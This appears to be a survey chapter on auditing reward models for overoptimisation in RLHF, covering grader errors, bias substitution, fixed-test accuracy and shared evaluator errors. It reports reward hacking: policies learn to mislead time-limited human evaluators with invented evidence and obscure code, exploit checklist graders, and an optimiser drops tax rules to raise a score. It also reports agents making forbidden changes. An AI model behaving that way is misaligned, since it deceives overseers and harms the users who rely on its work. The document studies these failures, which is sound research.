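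However, training barely changed the policies' sycophancy. The shift towards the wrong answer stayed within 9 points of its starting value in every pairing, though one figure is very uncertain because that policy hardly ever committed to an answer. If agreeing with the user doesn't affect a policy's score, training doesn't push the policy to become more or less sycophantic. The proxy-reference gap can't reveal an error like this, because subtracting the starting scores cancels it. To find persistent errors, an auditor should also compare the proxy and reference scores before any optimisation.

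The probes don't show how much of the remaining gap these behaviours explain. Inventing details about fictitious laws can explain little of it, because the prompts used to measure the gap hardly ever mention such laws. The same preference for confident specifics could still inflate the scores of ordinary answers, but measuring how much it adds to the gap would require finding and editing unsupported claims in those answers.

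### How graders misapply a checklist

Errors are easier to trace when the proxy is a language model that grades answers against a checklist, because each point of the score belongs to a particular criterion. The grader's output also includes an explanation for each point awarded. Mahmoud and colleagues used this to follow individual mistakes through training.

The same 7-billion-parameter policy was trained four times, once for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and grader (weak or strong). The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of the three-model reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects. Most of the weak grader's mistakes in science favoured the policy. It gave undeserved credit on 19.8% of science criteria and withheld deserved credit on 4.4%.

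Mahmoud and colleagues tracked undeserved credit during training by computing an exploitation rate on 300 test prompts. This is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject. Suppose the grader has started to credit three criteria since the last checkpoint, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If the panel unanimously rejects the first, disagrees about the second and unanimously accepts the third, the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. The disputed criterion doesn't count as exploitation, although it earns nothing in the reference score, which requires unanimity. The researchers therefore treat the rate as a lower bound on undeserved credit.

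Under the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it showed no upward trend in either field, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. When the researchers repeated the weak-grader medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger policies reached higher reference scores, but the rate again climbed by about 25 points from 39%.

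The rate can rise even if the policy isn't finding new exploits faster, because genuine improvements may be running out while undeserved credits continue at the same pace. Some of the low rates under the strong grader, 15% to 21%, may reflect mistakes by the panel. On a measure that weighs passes and failures equally, the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 for agreement with medical experts' labels, about the same as the individual panel models, which scored between 79.7 and 80.9.

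To find out why graders awarded undeserved credit, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 each criterion, the grader's reason for accepting it and the panel's reasons for rejecting it. GPT-5.4 then described the grader's error in one sentence. Across 53,447 cases, the descriptions fell into three types. The examples in the table are invented, apart from the criterion about plasma, which comes from the medical checklists.

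| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial compound: accepting part of what the criterion requires | 36.0% | The answer must recommend a blood test and a follow-up visit, but recommends only the test. |
| Implicit as explicit: crediting something the answer leaves unstated | 34.6% | The answer must tell the patient to stop taking ibuprofen, but only mentions that it can harm the kidneys. |
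| Imprecise verification: accepting a loose match | 29.4% | The answer must state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, but only mentions that pregnancy affects the blood. |

When the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, it had nearly always checked one required element and skipped another. Lists with too few items accounted for only about 3% of all cases. When the grader credited unstated content, it had inferred the claim from context about half the time, and in the other cases the claim lacked a required reason or qualification. Most loose matches shared only a broad topic with the criterion.

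The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. The proportions also barely changed during training or between medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from the difficulty of grading against checklists rather than from weaknesses specific to one model. However, they instructed GPT-5.4 to describe the logical structure of the error and leave out the subject matter, which would hide many differences between the two fields.

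The researchers also tested a warning sign that needs no panel. They had the policy write answers with the checklist in its instructions, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the checklist. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, this measure had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the reference score, and it peaked within 100 steps of that score. It can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it doesn't show which criteria the grader is getting wrong.

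As a check that involved neither the graders nor the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench, a public test of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to 1,000 prompts. With the weak grader, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Based on the paper's scores, the policy lost 19% of its gain, although the text gives 25%. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at step 450. Each run used only one seed, so the exact size of these changes is uncertain, but a different grader with different criteria confirmed that quality had declined under the weak grader and held up under the strong one. HealthBench is also a checklist, though, and when Mahmoud and colleagues had judges compare answers without one, they found that the training checklists were flawed too.

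## Why is accuracy on a fixed test set not enough?

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answer pairs in which they know the better answer. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. In the widely used benchmark *RewardBench* (2024), the two answers differ in subtle but checkable ways, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Some tests compare the better answer with several worse ones and count a success only if it outscores them all.

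Measuring accuracy on a fixed test set takes little compute because it involves no optimisation. Without optimisation, however, the test covers only answers collected in advance, and two reward models that agree on all of those can still train very different policies.

### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Suppose a policy answers the question about Venus's moon in three ways, and two reward models score the answers as follows.

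| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, Venus has no moon." | 70% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "Yes, Venus has one moon." | 30% | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| The essay about Neith | 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 1.9 |

A test set of ordinary answers would pair the first answer with the second, and both models would rank that pair correctly. Each answer also gets the same score from both models, so no other statistic computed from the test could distinguish them.

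Suppose the policy is then trained against each model with a KL penalty of strength c. The policy that best balances reward and penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/c), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Model B scores the essay 1.5 points above the correct answer, so if c is 0.1, training against B multiplies the essay's probability relative to the correct answer by e^15, or about 3.3 million. The policy trained against B therefore writes the essay 99.8% of the time, while the one trained against A almost always answers correctly.

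Adding the essay to the test set would expose model B, but the developer would have to know about the essay first.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Multiplying every score by 10 doesn't change the rankings, but it has the same effect on training as cutting the KL penalty to a tenth.

In *R-Align* (2026), two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, did about equally well on standard benchmarks but led to different results when each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of science, code and instruction-following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

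### Has the repair worked, or has the bias moved?

Developers also use fixed tests to check repairs. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers, so its developer subtracts a correction for length. On the test set, the scores no longer depend on length and accuracy is as good as before. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such results can't always show whether the repair worked, even if the test set includes the true quality of every answer.

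A repair can be judged by comparing the policy optimised against the original reward model with the one optimised against the repaired version. A successful repair raises true quality without changing any feature that shouldn't count, such as how confident the answers sound, apart from the one it targets. The result is bias substitution if quality doesn't rise and another such feature changes, and overcorrection if quality falls and no other such feature changes. A "contaminated success" raises quality but also changes another such feature.

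The repair subtracts a multiple of the unwanted feature, which the developer estimates on the test set. The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum for its KL penalty and that scores and features are bounded. Under these assumptions, the same repair to the same reward model can have any of the four outcomes, depending on the starting policy. The test answers, their scores and their true quality are identical in all four cases, so anything computed from them is too.

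The proof describes each answer by three numbers, which can stand for length, confidence and correctness. True quality is correctness alone. The original reward model adds all three numbers, and the repair removes length from the sum. The three numbers are unrelated in the test set but can be correlated in the starting policy's answers, in which case rewarding one also changes the others.

Suppose longer answers from the starting policy tend to be more correct, with a correlation of 0.5. If correctness and length each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the KL penalty has strength 1, training against the original reward model raises average correctness to 1.5, with 1 coming from rewarding correctness directly and 0.5 from rewarding length. After the repair removes the reward for length, training raises average correctness only to 1. If the correlation is −0.5 instead, rewarding length lowers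 correctness, and the repair raises the final average from 0.5 to 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Repair's effect on confidence | Repair's effect on correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

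The third row counts as substitution even though the answers become less confident, because the definition includes changes in either direction. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, the repair would make the answers more confident.

The theorem shows that a fixed test can fail in this way, but not how often it does. It also requires test answers that differ from the starting policy's own. If the test answers do come from that policy and the developer knows the penalty strength c, weighting each answer by e^(score/c) estimates what the optimised policy would do. This estimate is unreliable when optimisation favours rare answers. In the Venus example, a sample of 1,000 ordinary answers has only about a 10% chance of containing the essay.

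Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring true quality and the unwanted features on both optimised policies is enough to identify the outcome. The result follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, a reference score has to stand in for true quality.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in real training, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a public reward model for 600 steps. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

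| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The policy's stated confidence also became less informative. The probability that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test, MMLU, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they started, so the penalty caused both changes. But the penalty may also have removed useful content, so the extra confidence didn't necessarily cause the errors.

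Sycophancy didn't change significantly in these runs, although a reward for brevity could favour it. The researchers had examined 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that answers taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

The team also tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models. On one set of prompts, a correction reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all the answers pooled together. But best-of-n chooses between answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models favoured short answers after the correction. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before. In best-of-n tests, the corrections improved some results and worsened others. In one case, accuracy on maths problems fell by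 3.6 percentage points.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on repairing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the repair worked. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, counting the new tests of the two corrections. Another twelve reported better results from the optimised policy but didn't track a stated set of other unwanted features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure whether the optimised policy had improved. Many of these repairs may have worked, but the published evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that the bias shifted to another feature.

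### How well does accuracy predict the result?

If a reward model's errors were normal and independent of quality, accuracy would reveal everything about its average behaviour under best-of-n. Let s be the share of the score's variance that comes from quality, which is also the share of any proxy gain that is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, write accuracy on random pairs as an integral and solve it numerically, but it simplifies to

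accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

Half of the proxy gain would be real at an accuracy of 75%, and about nine tenths of it at 90%.

Their experiments didn't fit this curve well. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different proportions of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the reference and the other nine as proxies. For every pairing, they compared accuracy on RewardBench with the share of the achievable gain in reference score that the optimised policy obtained. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Some reward models with similar accuracy gave very different results. With one reference, the reference score hardly fell under heavy selection, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy. Reward models in use differ in more systematic ways than flipped labels, so accuracy may predict their results less well than it did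 in these experiments.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 public reward models on maths problems, where a correct answer is easy to recognise. For each model, they plotted the proxy score and the share of correct answers as the number of best-of-n draws rose to 1,024. Their measure of overoptimisation is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the curve for correct answers. They then tested how much of the variation in this measure each of 16 test designs could explain. The table gives some results for one policy.

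| Better answer | Worse answers | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Human solution | One by GPT-4 without preference training | 3% |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4 without preference training | 18% |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 21% |
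| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three by randomly chosen models | 92% |
| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | 94% |

The first row is the design RewardBench used for maths. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 after rewriting, and the GPT-4 answers were wordy. A reward model could therefore do well just by preferring short answers. The best designs removed such giveaways and compared answers from many models.

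The benchmark designs that tracked overoptimisation most closely were not the best at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. One design explained about 90% of the variation in overoptimisation but 74% of the variation in reinforcement learning results, where another design explained 83%. With only 14 reward models, the difference may be partly chance, but Kim and colleagues see it as a reason not to tune a benchmark to their measure of overoptimisation.

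In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, accuracy predicted the results of optimisation slightly better when the test set had five answers per prompt instead of two. Matching the prompts to the intended use mattered more for best-of-n. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on maths, compared with 0.24 for accuracy on coding prompts. Taking the test answers from the policy to be optimised didn't reliably improve the prediction. The most informative pairs compared a top-ranked answer with a middling one for reinforcement learning, and a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n. That makes sense if reinforcement learning moves the policy further into the range where the reward model has to choose among only the best answers.

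Newer benchmarks have had mixed success in predicting results after optimisation. *RewardBench 2* (2025), on which reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original, reports that its scores correlate highly with those results. But it also found that a high score may not carry over to reinforcement learning when the policy and the reward model come from different model families, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results, and the two benchmarks it was compared with had lower correlations. All of these correlations are odd multiples of 1/35, which suggests that they were calculated from only six reward models. Such a small sample would make them very uncertain.

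*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's report on training a family of reasoning models, found that better RewardBench scores didn't necessarily lead to better chat results, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. An average score can hide such a weakness. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict the trained policy's performance better than its average results do.

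### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy can also be too strict, because it treats every misranked pair as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors hardly affect reinforcement learning and others speed it up.

Training generally makes an answer less likely if its proxy score is below the policy's average. Whether that score is slightly or far too low then makes little difference, unless the answer is one of the best available. Errors on very unlikely answers also have little effect, because an answer's influence on training is proportional to its probability.

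The theorem about improbable answers covers a fixed amount of training, and the longer the training, the rarer an answer has to be for the theorem to apply. The Venus essay is therefore not a counterexample, although it started with a probability of one in 10,000 and came to dominate. That calculation assumed training had reached its optimum, and the essay might never have appeared in a short run.

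A reward model's errors can help training when a mediocre answer is much more common than an excellent one. In the simplest version of the model, each answer gains probability at a rate equal to its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose a bad answer has a reward of 0 and a probability of 79%, a mediocre one has 0.5 and 20%, and an excellent one has 1 and 1%. The average reward is 0.11. The mediocre answer gains at a rate of 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.078, and the excellent one at 0.01 × 0.89 = 0.009, so the policy moves mainly towards the mediocre answer. Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer gains probability.

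The proofs assume a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact knowledge of the gradient. The researchers also tested the idea on real language models, using versions of accuracy that give less weight to harmless errors. These usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. A fixed list of pairs doesn't account for the starting policy or the training method, and how harmful an error is depends on both.

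### What fixed tests are good for

A developer choosing among dozens of reward models can't run a full training job with each. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a full run the best test but prohibitively expensive, so in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* they predict its outcome from cheaper tasks. Even without reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues' measure of overoptimisation took more than 500,000 model runs per reward model, compared with 5,400 for scoring 2,700 pairs.

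Fixed tests are also easy to repeat, because every reward model scores the same answers and policy training adds no variation. A poor result is clearly due to the reward model, while a poor policy might be due to the training settings. Low accuracy on a well-designed test is therefore a good reason to reject a reward model, but high accuracy only justifies further testing.

A fixed test can reveal more if it also measures how easily the reward model's preferences shift. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply ten kinds of change to existing pairs, including noise in users' prompts and variations in answer style. They use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each pair of scores into the probability that the better answer wins, then compare that probability before and after the change. If typos in the prompt reduce it from 82% to 74%, the reward model has become less certain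 for no good reason, but its accuracy stays the same.

The method tests whether the average drop could be due to chance, and measures its size by dividing the average by the standard deviation of the drops. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would give a flawless reward model at least one false alarm 40% of the time, so the procedure corrects for the number of tests. The size measure can rank a small, consistent drop above a larger, more variable one. An average drop of 2 points with a standard deviation of 2 counts as twice as large as a drop of 10 points with a standard deviation of 20. The method can also miss weaknesses that optimisation could find, because the developer has to think of the changes in advance.

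### What a clean audit leaves untested

Rescoring optimised answers avoids that limitation but has a similar one, because it tests only the answers that the optimisation reached. With best-of-256, the Venus essay would be among the candidates only about 2.5% of the time, so an audit could easily miss it. Reinforcement learning could also miss it if the KL penalty were strong. The table shows the answers of the optimal policy trained against model B.

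| Penalty strength c | Correct answer | Essay about Neith |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

An audit at c = 0.5 would show a clear improvement over the 70% of answers that were correct before training, but the same reward model would ruin the policy at c = 0.1.

The audit's result also depends on the starting policy. In the proof by Lamparth and colleagues, an audit of the repaired reward model would find higher quality with the first starting policy and lower quality with the fourth. Such differences also occur in practice, since the capture indices that Wang and colleagues measured depended heavily on the policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the training algorithm, the amount of computation and other settings could also change the result, and that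 nobody knows which of these choices matter most.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repaired reward model with at least two starting policies from different model families, using best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run. They also recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy, regardless of which feature the repair targeted. Even then, they say, a good result rules out substitution only "within the measured panel" of features. A developer who later weakens the KL penalty, trains for longer or changes the starting policy needs to repeat the audit, even if the reward model hasn't changed.

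## What if the stronger evaluator is wrong too?

Suppose the reference evaluator in the Venus example had no encyclopedia. It might overrate the essay about Neith, as the reward model did, and score the short answer 0.5 and the essay 1.8. The proxy score would then rise by 1.5 and the reference score by 1.3, a gap of only 0.2, even though the policy has replaced a correct answer with five paragraphs of made-up claims.

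An audit measures the disagreement between the reward model and the stronger evaluator, so it misses errors they share. It can also report a problem that doesn't exist if the stronger evaluator is wrong and the reward model is right.

### Errors that cancel

The earlier model of selection assumed that the two evaluators' errors were unrelated. Adding a shared error gives

proxy score = quality + shared error + proxy's own error

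reference score = quality + shared error + reference's own error

Subtracting one from the other removes the quality and the shared error, so only the evaluators' own errors can produce a gap.

Suppose all the parts are independent and normally distributed. Quality has a variance of 1, the shared error 0.5 and the proxy's own error 0.5, and the reference has no error of its own. The proxy score has a variance of 2, as before, so the best of 100 answers has a mean proxy score of 3.55. Each part contributes in proportion to its variance, so 1.77 of this is quality and 0.89 comes from each of the two errors. The proxy therefore overstates the winner's quality by 1.77. But the winner's reference score includes the shared error and is 2.66, so the audit shows a gap of only 0.89.

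The table varies how much of the proxy's error is shared. The true overstatement is 1.77 in every row.

| Variance of shared error | Variance of proxy's own error | Winner's reference score | Gap | Correlation between evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.22 | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.66 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.10 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.55 | 0 | 1.00 |

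The more error the evaluators share, the better the reward model looks, so a high correlation between them is weak evidence that either is accurate. Using more prompts doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong number more precise. Stronger selection doesn't help either, because at n = 1,000 the gap is 1.15, still half the true overstatement of 2.29.

In many of the experiments described so far, the proxies share errors with the reference model because it also labelled the comparisons used to train them. A proxy that learned perfectly from those labels would copy every mistake of the reference model and show no gap.

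### Readers with three minutes

Evaluators can share an error because they lack the same information or take the same shortcut. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy trained against a flawed reward would also mislead people. They compared people's verdicts with the correct answers before and after training, on a reading task and a programming task.

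In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter policy received a question about a long passage and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and three to five readers without a time limit had established the correct answers. One reward model was trained on human evaluations of such arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbot answers. The researchers then hired 35 people with experience of reading tasks, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

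In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed the full set of tests, 34 on average. This task had no learned reward model. The training reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward closely approximated people's verdicts. Its correlation with them was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts and above the 0.49 between the full tests and people's verdicts.

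| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. An auditor who used these people as the reference evaluator would have concluded that all three training runs succeeded, even though correctness hardly improved in any of them. In the first run, the evaluators ended up performing worse than chance.

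The evaluators put in no less effort after training. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the policy improved at the task and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to be responsible.

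The policies had learned to produce errors that are hard to spot in a short time. Before training, arguments for a wrong answer sometimes defended one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, the arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Programs became harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on tests. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its errors were easier to catch.

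### How realistic was the experiment?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on these results and found problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the reading task, neither reward model saw the passage when scoring the policy's arguments, so neither could reliably reward correct answers. The policy saw only the first few hundred tokens of it, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to answer 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. A policy in that position can learn to sound right without being able to learn which answers are correct. In the replication of the original set-up, the trained policies chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

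Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall. The full passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the newer model or the new prompts stopped the decline even without it.

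They reran only the reading task with the general reward model, and they did not repeat the human evaluations. They found that the training code for the programming task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. That may have encouraged dense programs, though they doubt that it explains most of the effect.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that cutting long inputs is common in training, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated human judges who don't have time to check a long text. They maintain that the deception was unintended.

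The criticism seriously weakens the reading experiment as evidence of what ordinary RLHF does, but weakens it much less as an example of shared error. The reward model had no access to the passage, the evaluators had three minutes to search 5,000 tokens, and the policy learned to write arguments that satisfied both. The human error rates are real measurements, but they come from an extreme case.

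Evaluators' ratings and misleading language also rose together in a later experiment with a different design. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of answers their top rating, an increase of 48% over the starting model. On the Marketplace test, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with technically true statements).

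### Strong graders with the same checklist

More capable graders don't help if the mistake is in the instructions they share. Mahmoud and colleagues gave their training grader and their reference panel the same checklists, so a fault in a checklist affected both scores. To look for such faults, they had the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader with the original model's answers. With the checklist, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%.

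The same models gave both verdicts, so a lack of ability can't explain the reversal. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.02 points lower for overall quality. They scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

The checklists mostly rewarded answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. A second group, which covered whether a claim is true or whether the answer avoids something forbidden, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met in the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

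Suppose a checklist has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for facts to mention and one that forbids false statements. A short, accurate answer mentions three of the facts and scores 4 out of 10. A long answer mentions six but makes several false statements, so it scores 6. A perfect grader would also give these scores, so a reference panel using this checklist would confirm the whole gain.

The trained model's answers did become longer, with more claims and more incorrect ones. These findings are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues haven't tested whether rebalancing the checklists would solve the problem. Across all four training runs, overall quality without the checklist still fell less under the strong grader than under the weak one. It fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science.

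The HealthBench results seemed to show that quality held up under the strong grader, but they now look less reassuring. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria independently, but 76.1% of the weight in those criteria also goes to things an answer should contain. The judges without a checklist can also be wrong, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluators may share other failures. Still, a medical answer with more false claims is hard to see as an improvement.

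### Evaluators from the same family

Two evaluators may also share errors because they come from the same pretrained model. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors. Their own experiments tested whether a reward model favours policies from its own family.

The reward models slightly favoured answers from their own family, overrating them relative to the reference score by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more than reward models from other families did. This gap was already 0.11 to 0.14 at n = 1, before any selection, and barely changed as n grew to 256. Policies trained with reinforcement learning also didn't exploit a related reward model any more than an unrelated one.

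A constant advantage cancels out of the proxy-reference gap, but it affects direct comparisons. If a Qwen policy and a Llama policy are equally good, a Qwen evaluator with this bias would score the Qwen policy about a tenth of a standard deviation higher, which could decide a close comparison.

These results come from small models and concern the relationship between the policy and the proxy. For an audit, it is more worrying if the proxy and the reference evaluator are related, because any error they both inherited would cancel out of the gap between their scores, even if optimisation made that error much larger.

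### When the labels are wrong

Even an evaluator that only compares answers with a key can be wrong, because the key may contain mistakes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote an AI agent's instructions for reviewing contracts and kept the versions that scored well. A faulty program had created the answer key from human reviewers' decisions. When a record lacked a particular piece of text, the program labelled the contract clause acceptable, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation.

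One agreement lacked compulsory tax clauses, and the agent correctly said so. The judge followed the label and counted the warning as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which improved the score but made the agent worse at its job. Wahi reports this as a production incident and doesn't estimate how common such errors are.

The effect of bad labels on an audit depends on which scores use them. If the training score and the reference score both do, they share the error and no gap appears between them. If only the reference score does, the audit can make a good policy look bad.

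Suppose an auditor has 100 contracts, ten of which are wrongly labelled "acceptable" even though they lack the tax clauses. Before training, the policy judges 70 of the other 90 correctly and misses all ten violations. After training, it judges 75 of the 90 correctly and catches all ten. Its true accuracy has risen from 70% to 85%, but its accuracy according to the labels has fallen from 80% to 75%. Random mistakes would do less harm, since flipping a tenth of the labels at random would, on average, only reduce the measured gain from 15 points to 12.

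### False gaps

The reference evaluator's own errors average out only if they are unrelated to whatever optimisation changes. Suppose training raises the share of a policy's answers written as lists from 20% to 90%, and readers find lists neither better nor worse than paragraphs. True quality rises by 1.0, and the reward model measures this correctly. The reference evaluator takes 1.0 off the score of each list, so its average rises by only 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. The gap is 0.7 and the capture index is 0.70, higher than in any of the pairings that Wang and colleagues trained, although this reward model has made no mistake.

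Wahi gives two examples of correct answers that an evaluator failed because of their form. In one, the agent and the human reviewer agreed that a clause about revenue targets didn't belong in a services agreement, but they explained the problem differently, and the judge failed the agent for leaving out an expected phrase. In the other, the agent had to quote the offending passage, and it passed only if the words in its quotation and the reviewer's overlapped by at least half. If the reviewer had marked 60 different words and the agent quoted the 25 that mattered, the overlap would be 25/60, or 42%, and the agent would fail. A policy that learned to quote more concisely would appear to get worse.

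The same evaluator can miss real errors with one set of instructions and raise false alarms with another. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded 2,160 simulated conversations between customers and AI agents for an airline and a shop. Two annotators labelled 120 of them and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling an ineligible reservation. A language model judging the transcripts passed 10 or 11 of these forbidden changes, depending on what it was given to read. A stronger model still passed 6. When Im gave the stronger model the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations the agents had handled correctly.

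The first judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the database, on only 56.2% of the 2,160 conversations. Repeating a judgement therefore reveals random variation in the evaluator but not a mistake that it makes every time. Im didn't optimise the agents against a judge, so the study shows how evaluators err but doesn't measure how those errors would affect training.

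### A disputed gap in molecule design

Researchers can also agree that a gap exists but disagree about its cause. In drug discovery, some programs search for new molecules that score highly with a classifier trained to predict whether a molecule will act on a biological target. Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, examined ways such programs go wrong. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, repeated the 2019 experiment and disputed its interpretation.

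In the original experiment, Renz and colleagues split a set of known molecules into two halves. They trained one classifier on the first half and optimised molecules against its score. As controls, they trained a second classifier on the same half with a different random seed and a third on the other half. Each classifier consisted of many decision trees, and its score was the fraction of trees that predicted activity. As the search continued, the optimised score rose, while the control scores lagged far behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of the first classifier or its training data.

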